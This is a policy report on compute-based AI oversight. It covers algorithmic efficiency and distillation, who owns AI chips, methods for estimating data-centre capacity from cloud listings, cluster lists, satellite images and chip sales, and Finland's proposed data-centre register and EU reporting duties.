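Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and finds faults in both methods. Trend lines like MIRI's often pass through only a handful of models, and have sometimes produced rates as implausible as 30,000-fold a year. Statistical models can be badly off if the assumed relationship between compute and capability is wrong. The review's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold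 to 50-fold. That seems fair given the poor evidence, and a decline of several-fold a year is likely.

Even on the slowest well-known estimate, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022. At that rate, a developer could have trained an equally capable model with about 1,000 in 2024. The same money also bought about 1.3 times as many operations each year. A monitoring scheme would therefore have to extend to smaller clusters over time or cover a lot of compute from the start.

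Who benefits from these savings depends on where they come from. If they come mainly from better data, a small developer can often obtain them by copying or buying the data. Some improvements in algorithms, however, save much more in large runs than in small ones, so a developer who can't train at large scale misses most of the saving. The Epoch AI review describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating much further, to 10^23 FLOP, gives a saving of more than 20,000 times.

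Epoch AI thinks data and scale both matter. It finds that data explains the improvement in models over the year before its review better than scale does, since training compute had not grown much in that time. This weakens the first premise, because it means the frontier itself can advance for a time without much larger training runs.

Finding a new method may also take far more compute than using it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an article by a member of a University of Chicago team, reports that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest algorithmic advances of the past, which did not simply carry over from small experiments. On this evidence, organisations with large clusters will probably keep making most of the discoveries, even if others later use them with little compute.

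### Distillation, post-training and inference

A developer can also save compute through distillation, in which someone else's strong model produces many answers and the developer trains a weaker model on them. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute.

Savings for modern general-purpose models are probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it. One with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 92.8 per cent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3, but only 49.1 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 71.5. Distillation can transfer a narrow skill with very little compute but is less effective for broad knowledge. Epoch AI concludes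 that distillation could reduce the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

A several-fold reduction in compute is still enough to change who can follow the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1, the OpenAI model it rivalled on some benchmarks. By the formula above, these runs would need about 1,300 and 13,000 H100s respectively. DeepSeek may also have used better methods, and the figure for o1 is very uncertain, so the tenfold difference does not measure the effect of distillation alone. Still, it shows that a developer can come close to a leading model with a far smaller cluster.

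Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, and someone has to train that model first with a large cluster. The owner can also keep its best model private or sell access only to selected customers. The first premise therefore holds only for whoever reaches a new level of ability first.

Post-training and inference weaken the link between a model's abilities and its initial training run. After that run, developers can improve the model by having it practise on problems, and improve its answers by giving it more time to reason or by running many copies and choosing the best result. The reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 used such methods. Ho and colleagues find that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, although their test often detects accelerations that did not happen.

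These methods also require compute. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, so a long phase of it can require a large cluster of its own. Running the finished model for a single user takes much less. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Someone who has obtained the weights of a capable model could therefore get better results from it with a cluster too small to appear in a national survey.

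### A rising frontier and a fixed danger

Defenders of compute-based oversight can accept all of this and reply that the frontier is rising too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that as costs fall, more developers can afford to train a model of a given performance (the access effect), and every developer can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). If a new method makes everyone's chips six times as effective, a company with 100,000 chips still has a hundred times the effective compute of one with 1,000. The company with the larger cluster keeps its lead and is likely to discover new abilities first.

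The leading developers have increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not match them, even by combining better methods of its own with copying the leaders' methods and distilling their models. Large firms can run more experiments, pay more for researchers, and copy their smaller rivals' ideas as easily as the rivals copy theirs. This argument is convincing for a government that wants to know who will build the most capable system next year.

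Overseeing only the largest compute users eventually fails to contain a particular dangerous ability. Suppose a model of a certain quality can help a novice make a biological weapon. A better model elsewhere does not make the first one safer, and every year more people can afford to train one as capable. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest compute users can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

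A rough calculation suggests how long that might be. Suppose the ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. In 90 days, a group with 1,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirty-third of the original developer's compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the group can reproduce the ability after a little over three years. At sixfold it takes just under two years, and at MIRI's twentyfold about fourteen months. The calculation assumes that the group learns of every improvement immediately, which makes the estimate too short, and that it keeps the same chips, which makes the estimate too long.

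A group does not need to train its own model if a developer publishes one with the same ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that frontier abilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. Once that happens, a map of clusters gives almost no information about who has the ability.

The map can still identify the companies likely to encounter such an ability first, which gives a government some time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues recommend using that time to test the leading models and build defences. In computer security, for instance, the strongest models could find and repair security flaws before weaker models exploit them. They think biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that a better model would do little to help defenders, and that governments may have to intervene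 in the spread of some capabilities.

Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that frontier training currently requires many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They argue for building the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, with controls on compute as an important part of the plan, but they list the viability of compute governance among the questions that still need research.

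### Who commands enough chips

Whether only a few parties have enough compute depends heavily on the size of the training run. The world had roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If all of them were installed and free, they could support about 120 simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4's, or about 6,000 of 10^25 FLOP. Renting the compute for one run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $11–21 million on the assumptions above, which many companies and most governments could afford.

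The number of developers training models above any fixed compute threshold is also growing. The first model over 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's records was Grok 3, in February 2025. Extrapolating from current trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These are counts of models, and one company can train several, but a threshold that once covered one developer will soon cover many. A government can raise the threshold to keep the list short, but it would then exclude models as capable as those that worried it earlier.

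Few parties have enough chips for the very largest runs, and those that do are not always the ones that train frontier models. Oracle and CoreWeave own large numbers of accelerators mainly to rent them out. Google had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and says that roughly half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. It uses some of the rest to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Meta, with about 2.3 million H100e, also uses a large part of its fleet to rank posts and advertisements, about half as of mid-2025 by outside estimates.

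The five leading frontier developers probably use less than half of the AI compute in operation. Epoch AI doesn't have a full breakdown of who uses the rest, but it suggests that likely users include smaller language-model companies, people running open models, and developers of systems for images, biology and robotics. A large cluster picked at random from a national map could therefore easily have nothing to do with frontier training.

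Conversely, a developer can carry out a frontier run without owning a large cluster, by renting one. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. On the same assumptions as before, Colossus 1 alone could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about seven weeks.

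Leaving aside who owns them, large clusters may become a more reliable sign of a frontier developer over the next few years. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five, at which point most large clusters would be used by frontier developers. Epoch AI presents this as a naive projection, and it would require AI companies to sustain extraordinary rates of investment.

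### From holding compute to training a frontier model

A developer needs much more compute than the formula suggests, because before the final training run it also runs experiments to test new methods, produces synthetic data, and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models.

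| Company | R&D spending on compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate what share of it went to final training runs, Denain and Wu converted the training compute of the companies' released models into dollars, using the same kind of formula as above, and divided the result by the reported spending. The estimates have wide error bars, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. The estimates also measure spending rather than operations. Final runs could account for a larger share of the actual FLOP, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

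Even so, the same pattern in three such different companies is good evidence that inventing a frontier model takes a larger cluster than the final run alone requires. This supports the argument that pioneers need large clusters, since they have to pay for the experiments, but weakens it for imitators. A company that already knows which methods work could in theory skip much of the experimentation and copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three cases.

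An observer who learned that a frontier developer was using 100,000 chips at full power could not assume that it was training its next model. Even if the observer could rule out inference, experiments and other research would be more likely, judging by their share of spending.

Skill is harder to see than compute and can matter as much. xAI had the chips to give Grok 4 more pretraining (the first and usually largest phase of training) than any earlier model. Yet *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, reports that experts did not consider it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. Grok 4 was still a strong model, but on Ho and colleagues' scale it ties with OpenAI's o3 at 2.51 and trails GPT-5 at 2.65.

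At the end of 2025, Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up in frontier AI. Pilz and colleagues warned in 2023 that large training runs are a difficult engineering problem, and that money for chips does not guarantee access to the researchers who can solve it.

If an inspector finds 160,000 H100s on one fast network, the company that controls them has enough hardware to complete a training run about the size of Grok 4's in three months. This is strong evidence of what the company might be able to do and a good reason to ask it questions, but not evidence that it intends such a run or has the skill to make it succeed. At the time of the visit, the cluster may be doing other work, such as selecting advertisements. To find out, the inspector would have to talk to the company's researchers, read its plans and examine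 records of what the cluster has been running.

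## Estimating capacity from public evidence

Researchers who map AI compute can rarely enter data centres to count the accelerators and check their model numbers, so they work from cloud companies' service listings, press releases, satellite photographs, building permits and company accounts. They use four main methods: counting the cloud regions that offer AI chips, listing individual clusters, estimating the capacity of single sites from overhead images, and dividing the world's chip sales among the buyers. Each method leaves out different things, so researchers can use one to check another.

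### Cloud regions with AI chips

Large cloud companies let customers choose the region where their work will run and show them which chips each region offers. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used this information to map cloud regions in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). In October 2023, they checked the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, recording every region, its country, and whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia chips there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. Customers could rent at least one of the chips in 101 of those regions, spread over 30 countries.

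The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. Seventeen, the "Compute North", had A100s or H100s, the chips most useful for training at the time. Another 13, the "Compute South", had only the older V100, which is better suited to running finished models than to training large ones. Every other country was in the "Compute Desert", including nine that had cloud regions but none of the five chips. The names only loosely match geography, since India is in the Compute North and Switzerland in the Compute South.

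The OECD has adopted the method, with the 2023 census as its pilot, and describes it in a working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025). The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports that 13 member countries had chips capable of training advanced models, four had chips suitable only for deployment, and the rest had no AI compute in the public cloud. It also counts 101 cloud regions in OECD countries, including those without AI chips. The number of regions worldwide that have AI chips is also 101, but this is a coincidence.

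The method is cheap, and anyone can repeat it. But like the later census of nine companies, it shows which types of chips a region has, not how many. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, and none would or could give a number. The experts said that some regions have so few AI chips that only a handful of customers can use them. They also generally agreed that American regions probably have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so a count of regions tends to understate the American lead. By that count China was ahead, with 27 regions offering AI chips compared with 22 in the United States. But A100s were available in 18 American regions and nine Chinese ones, and H100s were available in eight American regions and no Chinese ones.

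The census also leaves out Google's TPUs and government supercomputers, so it can miss substantial capacity. Finland, for example, falls in the Compute Desert because its one cloud region offered none of the five chips. But the town of Kajaani hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD accelerators.

In a newer version of the data, the OECD queries the providers' systems automatically and looks at availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region. It sorts chips into four tiers: those that can train models, those that can only fine-tune and run them, those that can only run them, and those that are no use for AI. A zone takes the tier of its best chip, so one with a few A100s is in the same tier as one full of Nvidia's newest B300s.

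This makes the count a poor guide to growth. Six large providers increased their number of cloud regions by only 7 per cent in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026). By Epoch AI's figures, the world's stock of delivered AI compute grew by about two-thirds in the second half of that year alone. Most of the new chips must have gone into existing regions or into clusters that the public can't rent.

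### Lists of individual clusters

A list of clusters can include the private machines that the cloud census omits, if someone has written about them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest public list of this kind, with about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. To qualify, a system had to contain AI chips, stand on a single campus, and begin operating with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at that time.

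The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time, and separate searches for each country and year. These searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted cluster names and chip counts from the pages, and removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates. The researchers then checked the candidates by hand and looked up each system's chips, owner, location and start date. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

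The Top500 ranking was another source, but it could not replace the searches. Owners enter it voluntarily, and a company that did so would have to take an expensive machine off paid work to run the ranking's test and would reveal its computing capacity to competitors. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, probably to avoid American sanctions. The test, LINPACK, measures 64-bit arithmetic, while AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar LINPACK scores, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit operations.

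Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They reached this figure by comparing the chips in the list with public estimates of total chip production.

| Chip | Share of production in the list |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300X | about 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | about 12% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips designed for sale in China | about 2% |

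Coverage is best for chips that are sold widely, because both the seller and the buyer gain from publicity. Google mostly keeps its TPUs for its own data centres and has little reason to describe them. Coverage also varies between companies. The list includes about 43 per cent of the H100s that Meta said it owned, 5 per cent of Google's and none of Apple's. It covers governments better than companies, so the true private share of AI compute is probably higher than the 80 per cent in the data.

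National shares are more reliable than such low coverage suggests. The United States had about 75 per cent of the listed performance and China 15 per cent. These shares would be misleading if the searches had missed a much larger proportion of capacity in one country than in the other. As a check, the researchers compared their Chinese systems with a market-research firm's estimate of all computing capacity in China, and again found coverage of 10 to 20 per cent. The shares are much weaker evidence for smaller countries, where adding one missed cluster could double the national total.

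Some entries are also guesses. Amazon, for instance, announced clusters of "more than 4,000" A100s, and the researchers had to choose a number. Starting dates are mostly announcement dates, which can be months off. Epoch AI has since taken over the dataset as *GPU clusters* and added planned systems, but its coverage figure is still from March 2025. Because compute is growing so quickly, that figure is a weak guide to how complete the list is now.

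### Estimating one site from above

Even a company that doesn't announce a data centre has to put up a building, cool it and connect it to power, and this work leaves visible evidence. Epoch AI uses such evidence in a public database of the largest AI data centres, and *Methodology* describes the procedure. Its researchers start from news reports, company statements or earlier lists, and often find new sites near known ones. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

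In a close-up image, a modern AI data centre can be distinguished from a warehouse by its large cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and a substation nearby. The generators usually burn diesel and need an air-quality permit, which local authorities often publish. The permit gives the number of generators and their power, and sometimes building plans and the owner's name. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it increasingly falls short of it.

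The cooling units give a separate estimate. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the capacity to remove heat limits how many computers can run. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how their capacity depends on visible features such as the number and diameter of fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

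total site power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power used by the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for most other companies.

An image of Google's data centre in Omaha showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute. Agreement this close is unusual. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Where other figures were available for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent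 of those figures, but this was not an independent test because the researchers had used the same figures to adjust the model.

The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are easy to underestimate because they have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

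Estimates are better when a site has several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six figures for total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Experts can still disagree. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, notes that Epoch AI expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

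### Colossus 2, from chillers to chips

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis shows how different pieces of public evidence can be combined to estimate capacity. Land clearing began next to an existing building in February 2025. That August, SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers and estimated that they provided roughly 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page that records the site's development, counts 121 chillers in an image from 8 September and also gives 200 MW. Several gas turbines to power the site were in place across the state border in Mississippi but were not yet fully connected.

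By 19 October the turbines looked connected, and Epoch AI concluded that the first cluster was running. The number of chips came from a different source, the prospectus that SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public. It described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI took this to mean the power of the servers, and added 14 per cent for networking and other equipment:

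210 MW × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW of IT power

Each processor can do about 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the cluster had the capacity of about 278,000 H100s.

The filing also described later clusters, and Epoch AI used images of new cooling equipment to estimate when each came into service. It estimated that the site had 556,000 H100e in April 2026, and 1,112,000 H100e with 946 MW of IT power in June. The June figure was harder to confirm because the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. Both are slightly below the estimate but well within the method's error.

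The photographs established the dates and showed that the company's numbers were plausible, but they did not show which chips the site used. Without the filing, Epoch AI would have had to infer the chip model from the owner's recent purchases. It does this for most sites, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold.

Images also help expose exaggerated claims. During the build-out, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. The trade-press article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that an Epoch AI image showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Cooling limits how many chips a company can run at full power, even if it has installed more.

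Counts of even large objects can be wrong, particularly when the number is changing. Campaign groups that sued over the Mississippi turbines in April 2026 believed there were 33. According to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, the state regulator later confirmed 46. Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May.

### From megawatts to chips

Many sites have no filing that lists their chips, and a government may know only that a data centre has 100 MW. The usual shortcut, from Epoch AI's *FAQ*, is the doubling rule already applied to a 20 MW site:

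chips = site power ÷ (2 × rated power per chip)

An H100 is rated at 700 watts and the formula allows twice that per chip, so a 100 MW site could hold 100,000,000 ÷ 1,400, or about 71,000 H100s. It could instead hold 50,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which are rated at 1,000 watts. Each B200 is about 2.27 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so together they are worth about 114,000 H100e. These figures are rough maximums, because a site full of web servers or video storage has no AI compute. The government therefore needs separate evidence that the site has AI chips before it uses the formula.

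The factor of two is also approximate. Pilz and colleagues multiply the chips' rated power by 2.03 to allow for other computing equipment, then by 1.10 for cooling and electrical losses in 2025. On these assumptions, 100 MW would power only 64,000 H100s. They report that the first Colossus data centre had 200,000 chips on 300 MW, or 67,000 per 100 MW. That figure falls between the two results, but it may not be independent evidence, because they calculated the power of most of their systems with the same formula.

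The shortcut of 114,000 H100e per 100 MW for B200s refers to total site power, which is easy to confuse with IT power. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had 116,000 H100e per 100 MW of IT power, which seems to confirm the shortcut only if the two are confused. Across the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracked in late November 2026, total power was 19.6 GW and IT power 15.1 GW, a ratio of 1.3. At that ratio, the first cluster needed about 310 MW in total and had roughly 90,000 H100e per 100 MW of site power. The shortcut would have overestimated its compute by more than a quarter.

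The type of chip matters as much as the overheads. The table compares four of the largest sites with Google's data centre in Omaha, using figures from Epoch AI's database and its page *Google Omaha*.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
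| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Omaha (Google) | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third most compute. Amazon and Google largely use chips of their own design, and Omaha still has several older generations of TPU. The other three sites use recent Nvidia chips and get about 50% more compute per megawatt. Epoch AI derived many of these H100e figures from power, so the table reflects its assumptions about chips as well as the chips themselves.

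Electricity bills reflect average consumption, which Epoch AI estimates at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity for these sites because equipment is sometimes idle or under maintenance. A site that uses 100 MW on average may therefore have a capacity of 125 to 167 MW. Anyone who uses grid connections, permits, meter readings or official power surveys has to establish what each source's megawatt figures measure.

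### Dividing up the world's chip sales

The fourth method starts from Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips the main suppliers have delivered. Revenue alone doesn't show how many chips of each generation a company has sold, so the mix of products matters. The Decoder reports that by January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10 per cent.

Epoch AI then divides the deliveries among the buyers to estimate what each company owns. Since neither the totals nor the buyers' shares are certain, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible values. It reports the median and the range that contains 90 per cent of the results.

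Sales figures can include chips missing from news reports and satellite images, as long as the suppliers recorded selling them. But they also include chips that are not yet installed, some of which have not reached a data centre. As Epoch AI notes, Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The estimates leave out chips that the suppliers have made but not sold, and treat chips smuggled into China separately from official sales.

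For a national map, the biggest gap is still the location of the chips. Nvidia reports sales for "sovereign AI", meaning projects supported by governments outside the United States, which made up about 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025, but it does not break these sales down by country. Even these chips mostly belong to companies rather than states.

Applying the regional shares in the list of clusters to the sales total gives a rough figure for each region. In March 2025 the list had about 850,000 H100e in the United States, three-quarters of the total, and 50,000 in the European Union, between 4 and 5 per cent. If the European share stayed the same, the European Union had around 900,000 of the roughly 20 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025. This estimate also assumes that the researchers missed the same proportion of clusters in Europe as elsewhere, which nobody has tested. For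 a small country, the result would depend almost entirely on whether the list included its largest cluster.

### Checking known sites against sales

The estimated number of chips at known sites should be lower than the total number sold, since these sites hold only some of the chips that suppliers have delivered. If a company's sites appear to hold more chips than it has bought or rented, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

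*Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, reports that the sites in its database had 5.2 million H100e in operation on 31 March 2026, or 26 per cent of a world total of 20.2 million. The world total is close to Epoch AI's figure for deliveries up to the end of 2025, which fits its assumption that chips enter use three months after sale. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the coverage of its database at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent.

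Much of the increase came from better coverage rather than new construction. In November, the 96 sites in the database had 15.8 million H100e, three times the database's total for March. If that was 46 per cent of the world's compute, the world total was about 34 million, 1.7 times the world total estimated for March. A government that tracked known sites in the same way could easily mistake its progress in finding clusters for rapid construction.

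The calculation leaves about 18 million H100e outside the known sites. These chips need not be hidden, because the database concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally omits those that opened before 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW could together have a lot of compute. If 50 MW sites had the same compute per megawatt as the tracked ones, about 350 of them would account for the remainder. That number is plausible, since Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Some of the remainder may also be chips still waiting to be installed, or an error in one of the totals.

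The amount of compute outside known sites is too uncertain to reveal a secret cluster. Epoch AI's interval puts it between a fifth and 70 per cent of the world's total. Even a cluster of a million H100 equivalents, about the size of Colossus 2, would be far smaller than this margin of error.

The two totals are not fully independent either. Epoch AI uses its data on chip owners to guess which chips a site contains, and uses some of its site estimates to work out what companies own. Its figure for SpaceXAI's chips, for example, comes from its study of the company's data centres, so it can't be used to check the estimates for those sites. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it estimates sites.

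No public source gives total chip deliveries by country, so a government can't make the same comparison for its own territory. If researchers find 300,000 H100e at known sites in a country, its government can treat that as an approximate minimum. To find out how much more there is, it would need import records or reports from operators.

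## Registers and surveys of data centres

Duties to report on data centres come mainly from energy and infrastructure law, so they reflect the needs of electricity planners more than those of people overseeing AI. A register is a list of named sites that operators must keep up to date. A survey is a questionnaire from which a statistical agency calculates totals, and a licence is a permission a company needs to operate. Several such instruments appeared in 2026, but most are still proposals. A government would learn a good deal from them about megawatts and operators, but much less about accelerators, the networks between them or the tenants who use them.

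### Finland's proposed register

The fullest example is a Finnish bill for a data centre register, HE 282/2026, which the government sent to Parliament on 29 October 2026. Parliament had not passed it by 20 November, when Legal 500 published *Data Centre Register Proposal* (2026), a lawyers' guide for operators. The law would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the National Emergency Supply Agency (NESA) would keep the register.

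The duty would apply to planned and working data centres in Finland with at least 0.5 MW of IT power (not total site power). A developer would have to notify NESA within 30 days of signing a grid connection agreement, and always before construction starts. Sites already built or under construction, and projects that already have a grid agreement, would have until 30 June 2027.

According to the legal-news site Mondaq's summary of an earlier draft, the duty to file would fall on the operator or, if the project has none yet, on the direct owner of the data centre or its building. Integrated buildings and known later phases count together, so a developer could not avoid filing by dividing a campus into halls of 0.4 MW.

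Many of the fields are what a grid planner would ask for: location, timetable, capacity, electricity and water use, backup power, plans for waste heat, and a five-year forecast of electricity demand. Others are unusual in an energy register. Operators would have to say who controls the site, what it is intended for, which countries staff maintain and remotely administer it from, and whether anyone has a duty to disclose information to a country outside the EU.

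These fields would help with the problem of foreign legal reach. Suppose an American company runs a site near Helsinki and its engineers administer the machines from Ireland and India. A map by territory would show a Finnish data centre. The register would also show that an American company controls the site, which two countries engineers can log in from, and any American law that could require the company to hand over data. It would not show who uses the machines, because an engineer in India may be maintaining them for a customer in Germany. Neither summary lists a field for the number or type of chips, the network or the tenants.

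"Intended use" is the field most relevant to AI, but its value depends on whether operators must give answers as specific as "AI training" or can write "cloud services", which would cover almost anything. Operators also answer before construction, often long before the machines arrive. They would have to give advance notice of significant changes in a site's scale or nature, with some exemptions for changes in IT power. But an operator could nearly double a site's compute by installing newer chips within the same power budget, and might reasonably decide that neither the site's scale nor its nature had changed.

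The register should stay fairly current on companies and buildings. Operators would report changes of ownership, control or operator within 60 days (up from 30 in the draft), and the start, suspension or end of operations within 30 days. The register's main advantage over satellite images is early notice, since images show a site only once the land has been cleared.

NESA would publish quarterly summaries of aggregate figures only, without confidential information. It could share details of individual sites with grid companies and designated public bodies that need them for their statutory tasks, even where confidentiality rules would otherwise prevent it. An authority responsible for AI could therefore see these details if it were designated and needed them for a statutory task.

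Registration is not a permit, and NESA could not use it to stop a project. If an operator failed to file a notification, or filed a seriously deficient one, NESA could order it to comply and back the order with a conditional fine, which the operator would pay only if it disobeyed the order.

### The European Union's reporting duty

Finnish operators already report under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which has the same threshold of 500 kW of IT power. Each year they must submit figures such as energy consumption, power usage effectiveness (PUE), waste heat reuse and the share of renewable energy. The European Commission keeps these in a database and publishes them only in aggregate.

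The directive also requires operators to publish some information. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi energiatehokkuuslain muuttamisesta* (2024), the bill that carried this duty into national law, gave the Energy Authority rights to demand information and make inspections. The act, Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki energiatehokkuuslain muuttamisesta* (2024), followed in December. Under the proposal in the economy ministry's consultation, Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's *Hallituksen esitys laiksi energiatehokkuuslain muuttamisesta* (2024), operators would publish information such as a site's name, floor area and performance by 15 May each year.

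A right to inspect is of little use without staff to carry out the inspections. In its 2024 response to that consultation, the Energy Authority (Energiavirasto) itself objected that the draft did not assess what supervision would cost the authorities. It drew particular attention to the specialist skills the work would need.

In Capacity Media's account of an industry panel, *Managing national and international data centre reporting requirements in 2025*, the consultant John Booth blamed delayed timelines and inconsistent national portals for the early difficulties with EU reporting. Andy Lawrence of the Uptime Institute, which studies the industry, thought the directive had still improved matters, and that European data centres now had better numbers than those elsewhere. But he found surprisingly little data on water, carbon and server utilisation. He put collection at about 40 per cent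 for emissions from purchased electricity, which he would have expected to be easy to collect, and about 15 per cent for emissions elsewhere in the supply chain.

These are one expert's rough figures, not an audit of the EU database, but they suggest that operators may not have the numbers they are legally required to report. One of the gaps is server utilisation, which is among the few measures that would show a regulator how heavily the machines are used.

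Booth also criticised the threshold, which was originally proposed at 100 kW. He said that lobbying by telecom companies had raised it to 500 kW. A telecom company's many small sites can together use as much power as a large colocation centre, and he wanted such companies to report the total. The threshold matters less for oversight of AI training, because a 500 kW site is very small for a frontier training run. It matters more for inference, which a company can spread over many small sites.

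### Data that operators do not have

The figures the directive requires include server capacity, storage capacity and bandwidth, which come closer to describing computing than megawatts do. Operators of colocation centres object that this information belongs to their tenants. Mark Moloney of CyrusOne, which runs data centres across Europe, told the panel, "We can't share something we don't have or have ownership of." He also asked why regulators wanted such figures if the law was about efficiency. Luisa Cardani of techUK, a British trade association, said that contracts and non-disclosure agreements make some of the information very difficult to provide.

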